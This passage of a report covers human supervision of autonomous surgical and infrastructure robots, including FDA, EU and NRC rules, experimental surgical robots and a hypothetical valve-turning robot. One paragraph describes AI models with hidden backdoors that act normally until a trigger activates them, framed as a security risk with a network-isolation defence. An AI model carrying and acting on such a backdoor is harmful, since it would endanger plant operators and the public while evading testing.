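The bedside team's work changes less. Somebody still has to change instruments, clear the camera and watch the arms, and the anaesthetist still has to be able to halt the operation. But the assistant can no longer assume that a pause means the surgeon is thinking, because an arm that has stopped beside the assistant's hand may start again by itself.

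### Binding rules

The FDA calls a teleoperated system such as the da Vinci a "robotically-assisted surgical device", a term that implies the surgeon stays in direct control. The FDA also allows other kinds of surgical robots and has cleared the bone-milling TSolution One.

*Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026) describes how a device's route to the US market depends on its risk. For a moderate-risk device (class II), the manufacturer usually files a 510(k) submission, which must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no such device exists, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route, and the FDA then writes special controls that later devices of the same type must meet. A high-risk device (class III) generally needs premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

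All the surgical robots in Lee and colleagues' review were moderate-risk (class II) devices, but adding autonomy could change a robot's classification. A manufacturer whose teleoperated robot learns to suture would have to argue that it is equivalent to one the surgeon controls for every stitch. Agler, a deputy office director in the FDA's device centre, says a class II device may need premarket approval once autonomy is added, and advises manufacturers to talk to the agency early.

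The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, so hospitals and professional bodies decide how much training a console surgeon needs and whether the bedside assistant must be able to finish the operation alone. The agency influences supervision indirectly, through the robot designs it clears and their instructions for use.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires an independent body to assess surgical robots before sale. It has no rules on who must watch a robot or how closely, but it sets the order in which manufacturers must reduce risk. They must first make the design as safe as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and user training. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on a surgeon's vigilance to control a hazard that a mechanical limit could have removed. Powered devices must also have a means of reducing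 the danger from any single fault.

One of the Regulation's classification rules may become important for autonomous surgery. It puts treatment devices in the highest risk class if they include a diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient, and it lists closed-loop systems as an example. A robot that recognised a tumour's edge and cut along it might fit this description, but one that milled bone along a path approved by the surgeon would fit it less well. From August 2028, the AI Act's human-oversight duties will also apply to robots that contain AI.

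IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019, is the international safety standard for "robotically assisted surgical equipment" and adds to the general requirements in IEC 60601-1. Such standards are voluntary in themselves, but manufacturers use them to show regulators that a product is safe. Chinzei's working group left autonomous functions out of the draft, so a manufacturer that follows the standard must still work out how a surgeon should supervise a robot that sutures on its own.

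### Ideas under discussion at the FDA

Agler's slides from an August 2026 talk at a military health research symposium describe autonomy as a spectrum from full human control to full autonomy and place some robotic surgery tasks on it. The slides are not binding, but they show which risks FDA staff are considering. The device may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. Clinicians may defer to the device when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. They may also lose track of the patient's condition because they have less to do. The remedies she lists are all forms of testing, including human-factors tests, animal studies and clinical studies.

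She also gives an example of delegation that the FDA has already cleared. Moon Surgical's Maestro System recognises the surgeon's instruments and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centred. If it makes an error, the surgeon usually loses her view for a moment and can stop cutting until she gets it back.

Two weeks after Agler's talk, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states that this discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a change in policy. Comments are due by 19 October 2026.

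According to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper ranks risk along two axes. One is how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. The other is what the software does: give information, direct someone else's action, act under a health professional's supervision, or act fully autonomously. Supervision lowers the risk ranking, so manufacturers have a reason to claim it. But it only helps if the supervisor can stop an error in time, and Agler's first risk is that the supervisor cannot.

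The FDA is considering a competency-based approach to evaluating generative AI devices before sale, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. Regulators have usually tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but generative AI may have too many of both for this to be practical (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The new approach would begin by benchmarking the finished device on standard tests of knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. Clinical confirmation would follow, and could take several forms, from tests on past patient data to prospective studies (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

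One of these forms is shadow deployment, in which the device runs during real care without affecting it. For a surgical robot, software could watch an operation and propose movements while the surgeon operates as usual. Engineers could then compare the proposed movements with the surgeon's. The method would work for single decisions, such as which tube to clip, but less well for long sequences. The software's movements would never be carried out, so the test would not show how it responds to their results.

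The rabbit experiments are a reason for regulators not to rely on benchmarks alone. Yee and colleagues compared versions of their software by how well each predicted the surgeon's recorded movements, then let each one operate in a simulator. As they allowed more of the vision network to adapt to the surgical recordings, the prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained too far against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. The version with the best prediction score was therefore the most dangerous in the simulator. There were only 16 runs per version, but the increase in strain is large.

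The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the FDA's device centre has suggested this trade before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. The trade seems easier to defend for software that drafts notes than for a robot that cuts, since monitoring would find some of the robot's errors only after they had injured patients.

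The paper may not cover surgical robots. Its definition of generative AI refers to synthetic content such as images, text and audio. The rabbit robot used a diffusion model, a technique that also generates images, but its output was a series of movements. The FDA separately asks for views on agentic systems, which carry out several steps by themselves and leave fewer opportunities for human review. An autonomous surgical robot fits that description better. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

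### STAR

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), developed by Axel Krieger and colleagues, sews together two ends of bowel. According to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, the robot proposes a plan for the stitches and carries it out after a person approves it. The surgeon's role is the same as in bone milling.

In its best-known test, STAR operated laparoscopically (through small incisions) on the bowels of four live pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that the robot's needle placement, stitch spacing and stitch size were more consistent than those of expert surgeons. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that the robot placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. About one stitch in three therefore needed a correction, but the finished row can still be very even when some stitches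 took several attempts.

According to The Robot Report, STAR needed specially marked tissue, a highly controlled environment and a rigid plan. These conditions made the robot easier to build and to supervise, since the surgeon knew in advance where each stitch should go.

### SRT-H

Krieger's group later built a robot that works without markers or a fixed path. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on eight pig gallbladders that were new to it, all ex vivo (removed from the animal). The robot completed its part of the operation on all eight without human intervention.

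That part was the middle of a gallbladder removal, after a surgeon has freed the gallbladder's duct and artery from the surrounding tissue and before the gallbladder comes out. The robot found the duct and artery, placed three clips on each, and cut between the clips. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* counts 17 steps. People still loaded the clips and swapped the clip applier for the cutter, and the robot paused by itself to let them.

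The software has two layers. Every three seconds, a planner processes recent camera frames and issues an instruction in ordinary language, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. If it detects that something has gone wrong, it issues a correction instead, such as to move the right arm to the right. A second model turns each instruction into about two seconds of movement. The group trained both models on recordings of people operating the same type of robot, including some in which the operator deliberately began from a mistake and then recovered.

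The robot corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows some of these corrections. In one, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the planner redirects it to a single tube. In others, the clip applier overshoots or the grasper misses the gallbladder.

Self-correction makes the robot more reliable but harder to supervise. A surgeon who sees the clip applier close in on both tubes has to decide whether to stop it or trust it to recover. If she stops it every time, she will interrupt most operations several times needlessly. If she learns to wait, she may also wait when the robot is about to close the clip. The planner updates only every three seconds, so a wrong movement can continue for about that long before the software has another chance to detect it.

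In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Krieger said his group ran the robot slowly so that people could intervene. In a small comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than a surgeon but moved more smoothly. The slow pace gave supervisors more time to intervene, so the experiment does not show that they could have kept up with a faster robot.

The tissue also made the task easier because it did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing. The group dyed some of it red to imitate blood, and the robot still worked, but dye does not keep flowing and cover the camera as blood can. Eight successes on such tissue show that the robot can do the task but provide very little evidence about rare failures.

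### Live rabbits

Yee and colleagues trained a robot on 849 demonstrations and tested it on live tissue. They recorded the demonstrations on four rabbits, with sensors attached to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, and then tried the robot once on each of four other rabbits. It completed three of the four operations.

The surgeon placed the instruments, checked the starting position and handed over control. The robot then grasped the appendix, lifted it, brought up the second instrument and cut with electric current. The surgeon did not touch the instruments during these movements, but she pressed a key to start each phase and could take back control at any moment.

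The original design left the choice of phase to software. In the live animals, the software's choice matched the surgeon's in only 24.6% of control steps. Simulations suggest that these mismatches would have made the robot fail more often. With the correct phase, it reached the tissue and closed on it without a safety violation in 81% of runs, compared with 25% when a predictor trained on recorded video chose the phase. The surgeon's keypress thus indicated whether it was time to cut, which the robot could not reliably determine itself.

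In the fourth rabbit, a protective limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot during the handover, and the surgeon finished by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute the stop to the controller, not the learned software. The distinction matters less for a hospital, because the surgeon has to take over either way. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

The three successful runs lasted 34.2, 16.8 and 14.7 seconds, so autonomous operating on live animals in this experiment totaled a little over a minute, including about 11 seconds of cutting current. That is enough to show that the operation is possible, but much too short to show whether a surgeon would stay alert through a whole list of such operations.

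### Humanoid robots under direct control

Surgeons at the University of California San Diego tested direct control of the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot not designed for surgery. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes two gallbladder removals they performed with it on live pigs. A senior surgeon steered the robot from a console with hand controls and a clutch pedal, and the robot made no surgical decisions.

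A purpose-built surgical robot pivots each instrument around the port mechanically. The humanoid had to do this in software, using a camera in its head to find the port. When the animal breathed or the robot's base drifted, the estimate of the port's position went wrong, and the team had to pause and recalibrate while the robot held the instruments still.

| | First operation | Second operation |
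|---|---|---|
| Active time at the console | 56 min 15 s | 31 min 59 s |
| Times the team positioned or recalibrated the robot | 8 | 4 |
| Pauses of more than three minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Pauses of less than one minute | 7 | 4 |

Liang and colleagues write that repositioning typically took at least three minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the first operation's eight repositionings and only two long pauses. The improvement in console time is clearer, but the same surgeon performed both operations and may have improved with practice.

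At the bedside, a second surgeon or a surgical fellow controlled the camera, held tissue aside and adjusted the instruments. The team removed one robotic arm and placed the clips by hand because no clip applier fitted the robot. They had agreed in advance to abandon the robot if the animal became unstable, if the surgeon could not see or reach well enough to continue safely, or if the robot's technical limits prevented safe completion, but they did not have to. The second pig had a small bile leak and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled.

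UC San Diego's press release *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes one operation by a humanoid with a human assistant and a second by two humanoids side by side. But according to Liang and colleagues, a second humanoid briefly held the camera and tissue in the first operation, and people did most of the bedside assisting in both. Their account is more detailed and a better guide to how many people the operations needed.

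On the test bench, the humanoid followed straight lines to within about 1.3 millimetres but missed the intended radius of a circle by about 10 millimetres. Liang and colleagues put the accuracy of clinical robots at around 1 millimetre. In the press release, however, one of the surgeons says the humanoid is just as precise as a specialised surgical robot. The users said that its limited strength and range of motion required the surgeon to be more vigilant, and four of them rated its readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5 on average. Under direct control, the surgeon is responsible for every movement, but she has less attention for the patient if she also has to compensate for the machine.

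### How much to delegate

In robotic surgery, camera control may be automated before cutting. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports a system that controlled the camera throughout complete operations on live tissue. The workload was lower and the picture was better than with a human assistant. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), surgeons operating on pigs switched between moving the camera by hand and letting the robot follow their instruments. This arrangement suits continuous supervision because the surgeon is already looking at the picture and notices a bad view at once.

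People disagree more about the instruments. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* takes a cautious view. It accepts that robots may perform selected parts of an operation, such as holding tissue, sealing standard vessels and firing a stapler, provided that the surgeon keeps control of the whole procedure. But it predicts that autonomy will come late to chest surgery, because the lungs move, the organs between them can shift, and the largest blood vessels are close by. A surgeon who notices an error there may have too little time to respond.

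Krieger expects delegation to happen step by step, much as cars gained brake and parking assistance before anyone tried to automate a whole journey. He told Science Friday that after the camera, robots might take over suction and holding tissue within a few years, but that procedures such as gallbladder removal would take longer. He wants "always surgeon supervision". He argues that because surgeons face a growing number of operations and get tired late in the day, they could let the robot do some portions while they watch and intervene if necessary.

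Both sides therefore want a surgeon to supervise, and they differ mainly about how soon she can let go of the controls. The cautious position currently has better support. STAR's live operations depended on marked tissue, SRT-H's eight successes were on tissue without blood flow, and the rabbit robot needed a surgeon to tell it when to cut. None of the three experiments measured how quickly a supervising surgeon could detect and correct a serious error.

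The shortage of surgeons is a weaker argument for delegating surgery to robots if a qualified surgeon must watch each robot throughout. The robot then saves her effort but not time, and a robot that is 41% slower takes more of her time. Michael Yip, one of the engineers behind the humanoid operations, hopes that remotely operated and autonomous humanoids will bring surgery to places without enough staff. Autonomous robots could do this only if one surgeon supervised several of them or a less qualified person supervised each one, and either change would weaken continuous supervision.

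An autonomous assistant could relieve the shortage without that change, because the operating surgeon would still be there. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid held the endoscope while a surgeon opened a sinus at the base of a cadaver's skull. A person still had to steer the robot, so for now it doesn't reduce the number of assistants needed.

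The gallbladder operation suggests a division of work that both sides could accept. Before anyone cuts, surgeons clear away enough tissue to be sure that only the duct and the artery enter the gallbladder, a check called the critical view of safety. Cutting the wrong duct can injure the patient for life, so the surgeon should confirm this view herself before the robot places the first clip. SRT-H already has to stop while people replace the clip applier with the cutter. A hospital could require the surgeon to check the clips during that stop and approve the cut before the robot continues.

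## Supervising robots in power, nuclear, water and transport systems

Utilities often use robots to keep people away from the work site. The supervisor therefore usually sits at a distance and sees only what the robot's sensors send back. Often a second person, typically a control-room operator, is responsible for the line, reactor or water main that the robot is working on, whereas the surgeon in the knee operation both supervises the robot and is responsible for the patient.

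### What the robots do now

Most infrastructure robots only observe. Sharma and Pursiainen describe drones that inspect transmission towers, crawling robots in water and wastewater systems, and underwater vehicles that check subsea structures. The snake-shaped robot that patrols power lines in Kunming also only observes.

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) uses remotely operated equipment to sample the fuel that melted in 2011. Operators in a separate room push a telescopic device about 22 metres long into the containment vessel of Unit 2 and grip a fragment at the far end. They recovered about 0.7 grams in November 2024 and about 0.2 grams in April 2025.

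The first attempt shows how much such work depends on the supervisor's view. In August 2024 TEPCO stopped before inserting the device because workers had arranged its push pipes in the wrong order. In September the cameras at the tip stopped sending pictures. The mechanism could still move, but nobody could see what it was about to touch, so TEPCO suspended the work, replaced the cameras and resumed in late October.

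A third group of robots works on live equipment. The two-armed robots in Heilongjiang and Luoyang, and the robot that fits bird repellents in Ningdong, all alter power lines while the current is on.

The distinction between robots that observe and robots that act matters because they fail differently. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish errors of omission, in which a system fails to act when it should, from errors of commission, in which it acts inappropriately. A drone that overlooks a cracked insulator makes an error of omission, while a robot that clamps a wire to the wrong conductor makes an error of commission that affects the grid immediately.

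Both kinds of robot need to know where they are. Many build a map as they move and locate themselves on it by matching landmarks they see to ones they recorded earlier, a technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a wrong match can cause "catastrophic drift" in both the map and the robot's estimate of its position. In a pump room with six identical valves, a robot could then stop in front of the wrong valve while its data showed it at the right one.

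### A robot that turns a valve

Suppose a water company sends a wheeled robot to an unstaffed pumping station, where it reads a pressure gauge and turns the handwheel of the valve beside it. Sharma and Pursiainen use valve turning as an example of a job that looks trivial for a person but is hard for a robot. The surroundings, the sensors, the robot's body and the task itself can all cause problems.

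The company could assign supervision as follows, using severity, reversibility and time to harm.

| Function | Who supervises | From where | Approval first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the valve | Robot operator, on the loop | Remote console | Once, to enter the room |
| Identify the valve | Robot operator, who compares the tag with the work order | Remote console, with a live picture | Yes, before the arm moves |
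| Read the gauge | Robot operator, who can check the photograph later | Remote console | No, unless somebody will act on the reading |
| Turn the handwheel | Plant operator for the water system and robot operator for the arm, both throughout | Control room and remote console | Yes, by the plant operator |
| Confirm the result | Plant operator | Control room, using a different instrument | Yes, before the robot leaves |

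Driving is the most autonomous function. The robot may steer around a pillar without operator approval, because a wrong turn delays it by a few seconds. If people might be in the room, it also needs a protective stop that works without the operator, because the operator could notice a technician too late.

Having a robot read a gauge is harmless if the number only goes into a maintenance record. It is more serious when somebody decides to open a valve because of the reading, since a misread gauge can then lead to a wrong action even if the robot turns the handwheel perfectly. The company should supervise a reading as strictly as the decision that depends on it.

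The turn itself needs two supervisors because the robot operator can see that the gripper has slipped but not that pressure is falling two streets away, while the plant operator can see only the pressure. They need a voice link and an agreed word for stopping, much like the console surgeon and the bedside assistant. One person could do both jobs at a small station, but she would have to watch two screens at the moment when each matters most. Sharma and Pursiainen note that constant alerts can overload an operator and cause late responses or misreadings.

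The last function is easy to leave out. A camera can show that the handwheel turned, but if the valve stem has sheared, the flow has not changed. A downstream flow meter, which doesn't depend on the robot's camera, would detect this.

### The same valve at a nuclear plant

Nuclear plants already have binding rules about who may operate equipment, and some would apply to this robot. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses* prohibits anyone but a licensed operator from manipulating a reactor's controls. Workers also need the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator who is present at the controls to operate other equipment that may affect the reactor's power or its reactivity (how readily the chain reaction speeds up or slows down).

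A valve in an office heating system falls outside both rules. A valve that changes the flow of cooling water could fall under the second rule, and a licensed operator would then have to consent before a robot turned the handwheel. The law would therefore require a human in the loop. Although the rule does not mention robots, it applies because of the valve's possible effect on the reactor, so the utility cannot avoid it by sending a robot instead of a worker.

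Paragraph (m) of the same section sets minimum staffing. Whenever a unit is operating, a senior operator must be in the control room. A licensed operator or senior operator must also be at the controls of each fuelled unit at all times. The NRC wrote these requirements after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to NRC staff guidance, they are based on studies of how many people a crew needs in normal operation and emergencies.

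A presence rule is easy to inspect but can still fail in practice. NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes a plant where both reactor operators left the control room while the reactor was at power. One senior operator remained with three unlicensed trainees, who were stationed at the controls and the senior operator's desk and were supposed to work under a licensed operator's direct supervision. One trainee realised that his supervisor had gone, and the senior operator then paged an operator to come back. A senior operator and trainees were still in the room in this case, but a remote supervisor who leaves her console may have no trainee beside her to notice.

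The strictest supervision in paragraph (m) concerns changes to the reactor core, including loading fuel. A senior operator must directly supervise the work, and the utility may not give that person any other duties during it. This rule comes closest to legally requiring continuous supervision. It also settles whether the supervisor may answer the telephone or watch a second machine, which many robot proposals leave open. A water company could adopt the same rule for the minute its robot takes to turn the valve.

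### Reactors that need less from their operators

For decades, a company that wanted fewer people in a highly automated control room needed an exemption. In its guidance for reviewing such requests, the NRC acknowledges that automation will probably change the size and duties of crews, and asks for analysis to justify each exemption.

A new set of NRC rules, Part 53, makes analysis the normal way to set the number of licensed operators. The NRC published the rules on 30 March 2026 and they took effect on 29 April, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Companies can use Part 53 or the older licensing rules, which remain in force. Under Part 53, applicants can base operator numbers on their own analyses, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC still has to approve the staffing plan.

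Part 53 divides plants into two classes. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a plant is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" if its design meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" and needs individually licensed operators and senior operators. Self-reliant plants use "generally licensed reactor operators" instead. *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators*, in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), grants these operators a general licence to manipulate the controls and direct one another's work. The NRC approves the programme that trains and examines them.

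This is effectively a binding oversight tier, although the law doesn't call it one. The law requires more of a person when the plant's safety depends on them doing the right thing in time. The AI Act starts instead from a product's purpose, and the surgical scales start from how much the machine does.

Even in the lower tier, people keep important powers. eCFR's *§ 53.730 Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires enough staff to monitor fuelled reactors continually. Operators at both classes of plant must be able to start a shutdown immediately "from their location". At a self-reliant plant, they must also be able to receive reactor data, send out maintenance crews promptly and immediately carry out their part of the emergency plan. The section is less specific about how far operators can be from the reactor than the older rule, which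 requires a senior operator in the control room.

The company also has to document how it divides each safety function between people, automation, active equipment such as pumps, and passive features such as coolant that circulates because hot liquid rises. A hospital or grid operator could do the same for a robot. This would show, for example, whether the human operator's stop button is the only protection against a certain failure or one of three.

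Designers also cannot automate in advance the decision to depart from a plant's licence conditions in an emergency. eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* allows a departure if it is needed immediately to protect public safety and no permitted action is evidently good enough, but a senior operator or generally licensed operator must approve it beforehand. The plant must also have engineering expertise available to its shift for situations that procedures and training do not cover. Sharma and Pursiainen similarly argue that people are better than AI at reframing a problem nobody planned for, although stress and overload impair human judgement in those conditions.

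Part 53 is less strict about valves than the older rule, though. Equipment that may affect reactivity or power, other than the controls, may be operated only while an operator is monitoring plant conditions, but Part 53 no longer requires that operator's consent. Oversight of a robot at a valve therefore formally moves from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop. Careful plant managers would probably keep the consent step in their own procedures, since getting consent takes only a phone call.

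The definitions in Part 53 limit who counts as an operator. In the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, "controls" are only those mechanisms that directly affect reactivity or power. An "auxiliary operator" runs other components and needs no licence under the rule. A robot that turns ordinary plant valves would be doing an auxiliary operator's job, but the definition covers only individuals, and the rule sets no training or proficiency test for a machine that takes over the work.

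The NRC has proposed going further for very small reactors. Its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), which proposes a new Part 57, covers designs from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, for places such as remote communities and military bases. According to NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, applicants could include off-site or autonomous operation in their designs, and staffing requirements would reflect smaller operator roles. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a fleet. Comments closed on 15 June 2026, and a presidential order requires a final rule by 23 November.

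The proposal compensates for less supervision by limiting the harm a reactor could do. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) lists two conditions a reactor must meet to qualify. In an accident, the dose at the site boundary may not exceed 1 rem, which is less than twice what an average American receives in a year from all sources. The reactor also may not contain more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium combined.

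The first condition depends on which accident the applicant analyses. An applicant may use the worst accident it can hypothesise, with pessimistic assumptions, or the worst credible one, which leaves out assumptions that are physically unrealistic or excessively cautious. The second method is more realistic but relies more on the analyst's judgement of what is credible. If that judgement is too optimistic, the reactor could have a worse accident than the analysis assumed, with fewer people watching it. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, which is sympathetic to lighter rules for low-consequence reactors, also lists the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation among the points that will decide whether the proposal works.

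Because the proposal relies on large numbers of small reactors built to standard designs, a single software fault could appear at many sites at about the same time, all under one operator. A dose limit for each reactor does not show whether that operator could cope. Experiments are needed to determine how many machines one person can watch, and the number depends on whether the machines fail one at a time.

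### Rules for AI controllers, mobile machines and drones

The nuclear rules so far concern operators and plants. In September 2024 the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper about the software itself, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sets out shared principles on topics such as human factors, system architecture and managing an AI system throughout its life, but it creates no legal duties. It covers any AI that a nuclear company uses, whether in a robot or in a program that schedules maintenance.

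Guidance from cybersecurity agencies has a similar status. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies in several countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computing that runs physical equipment, such as a controller that starts a pump. The agencies advise owners to keep a person responsible for safety decisions, to plan for the AI failing, and not to let large language models make safety decisions in these systems.

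The guidance matters for the valve robot because an attacker could misuse the connection between the robot and the plant. Sharma and Pursiainen describe models with a hidden backdoor that work normally until a trigger activates them. A company that tested a robot running such a model for a year would find nothing wrong. If the robot can send pictures out but cannot send commands into the plant's control network, an attacker who compromises it can turn only the valve in front of it, not the others in the city.

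The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets binding requirements for machines from 20 January 2027. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without permanent interaction with an operator. Where such a machine needs a supervisory function, the supervisor must remotely receive a complete and accurate view of its operation and movement, and warnings of present or impending danger that requires intervention.

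Through the supervisory function, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or bring it to a safe position and state. She may do so only when she can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are functioning. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

The Regulation describes this supervision as "non-permanent", so it does not require anyone to watch constantly. A warehouse vehicle that calls for help when it gets stuck could comply. The Regulation would cover the valve robot's drive through the pumping station quite well. It would not specify whose approval the water company needs before the robot turns the valve, because it places duties mainly on manufacturers and importers and concerns the safety of the machine, not the continuity of the water supply. It also excludes aircraft,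 as well as nuclear machinery whose compliance might undermine the safety of the installation.

In the United States, Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules requires the pilot or a visual observer to keep a small inspection drone within unaided sight. A utility that wants to fly along 50 kilometres of line from one desk needs a waiver or other FAA approval. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would make such flights routine. Responsibility would shift from the pilot to the operating company, which would appoint an operations supervisor for overall safety and flight coordinators to oversee the aircraft and intervene when necessary.

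These aviation rules mainly cover collisions and falling aircraft. They would treat a drone that misses a crack in an insulator the same as one that photographs it, provided both land safely. The utility therefore has to set its own requirement for checking the pictures.

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* of 2025 requires any organisation that deploys an AI system with full or partial control of critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of recognised frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Act sets no staffing level or reaction time.

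| Rule or guidance | Binding? | When it would reach the valve robot |
|---|---|---|
| NRC § 50.54 | Yes | The valve may affect the power or reactivity of a US reactor. |
| NRC Part 53 | Yes, at plants licensed under it | As above, with monitoring in place of consent. |
| Joint nuclear regulators' paper | No | A nuclear company uses AI in the robot or in the decision to turn the valve. |
| CISA and partners' guidance | No | AI is connected to the plant's control systems. |
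| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | A manufacturer sells the robot in the EU with an autonomous driving mode. |
| FAA Part 107 | Yes | Never on wheels, but it would cover a small drone that read the gauge from the air. |
| Montana's 2025 law | Yes | An AI system helps to control the water supply in Montana. |

The rows about AI would not cover a fixed program that turned the same valve every night, although that program could flood the same street. An AI program that opened the valve electrically from the control room, without any robot, would fall under the AI guidance but would not be mobile machinery. A company therefore needs to assess the valve's effects before it looks at either the robot or the software.

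### Actions too fast for people

Some protective actions have to happen before anyone could approve them. When a tree touches a high-voltage line, a very large current flows through the tree to the ground. This current can damage equipment and make generators fall out of step with one another. A relay, a device that measures current and voltage, detects the fault and signals a circuit breaker to open. On a major line, this sequence typically takes less than a tenth of a second. A person needs about two tenths of a second just to press a button when an expected light comes on, and far longer to understand an alarm.

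Requiring approval here would amount to having no protection, which is why Sharma and Pursiainen leave such actions to full automation within preset limits.

People still exercise control, but they do so beforehand. A common type of relay divides voltage by current to obtain the impedance:

Z = V / I

During a short circuit, the voltage falls and the current rises, so their ratio, Z, drops sharply. Engineers calculate the values of Z that faults at different distances would produce, and set the relay to trip when Z is in that range. They add delays so that the breaker nearest the fault opens first and a more distant one acts only if the first fails. Someone else can check the calculation, and technicians can inject test currents to confirm that the relay trips when it should. After each real trip, engineers can compare the recording with how they intended the relay to act. The relay may apply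 a rule hundreds of times after a person approves it once.

This arrangement can fail under conditions its engineers did not consider. On 14 August 2003 a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line in Ohio although the line had no short circuit. The relay worked as designed, but the line was heavily loaded and its voltage was low, so the ratio of voltage to current had fallen into the range set for a distant fault. The failures that followed spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario within about eight minutes, and some 50 million people lost power.

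The same event also gives the best argument for keeping people involved at a slower pace. The joint US–Canadian task force concluded that operators could have prevented the cascade by disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped. The first of the utility's major lines had failed an hour earlier, so they had time to act. But the utility's alarm software had stopped working even before that, and the operators did not know how much trouble they were in. Although no supervisor could have reacted faster than the relay, one with a working alarm could have kept the line from reaching the point at which the relay tripped it.

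Restoring service after an outage is slow enough for a person to approve each step. A wrong reconnection can cause a second outage, which usually does much more harm than waiting a minute for approval.

Part 53 applies the same logic to reactors that follow demand automatically. K&L Gates explain that § 50.54 does not currently allow this. Part 53 allows it if an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system can immediately refuse a request for power that could threaten safe operation. A protection system used for this must have more cautious trip points than those the plant normally relies on to protect the reactor. The rule requires only one of the three, so a company could let the grid's signals raise and lower the reactor's output with no person approving or refusing any of them.

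Fixed limits become more important when a learned controller makes the fast decisions, because engineers cannot list its responses in advance as they can for a relay. Sharma and Pursiainen cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, which covers using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. The AI might choose how to share load between batteries, for instance, while an ordinary relay disconnects any battery that exceeds its rated current. The relay serves as a runtime monitor whose setting people can verify without understanding the AI.

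Infrastructure robots rarely act within milliseconds, but the valve robot has a fast hazard of its own. Water moving through a pipe has momentum, and closing a valve quickly sends a pressure wave back along the pipe, known as water hammer. If the water stops abruptly, the rise in pressure is approximately

Δp = ρ × a × Δv

where ρ is the density of water, a is the speed of the wave in the pipe and Δv is the change in the water's speed. With a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, a wave speed of 1,200 metres per second and water flowing at 1 metre per second, the rise is 1.2 million pascals, or about 12 bar. That is several times the normal pressure in many city mains and can burst a weak pipe.

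The full pressure rise occurs if the valve closes before the wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes about 1.7 seconds in a pipe 1 kilometre long. A plant operator watching her screen would have to notice the pressure jump, understand it and stop the arm within that time, and by then most of the change in flow might already have happened. Limiting how fast the gripper may turn the handwheel removes the problem. Engineers can calculate the limit from the length of the pipe and store it in a controller that the robot's planning software cannot change. The operator still decides whether to close the valve, and the limit gives her time to watch the pressure and change her mind as it closes.

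## How well people can supervise continuously

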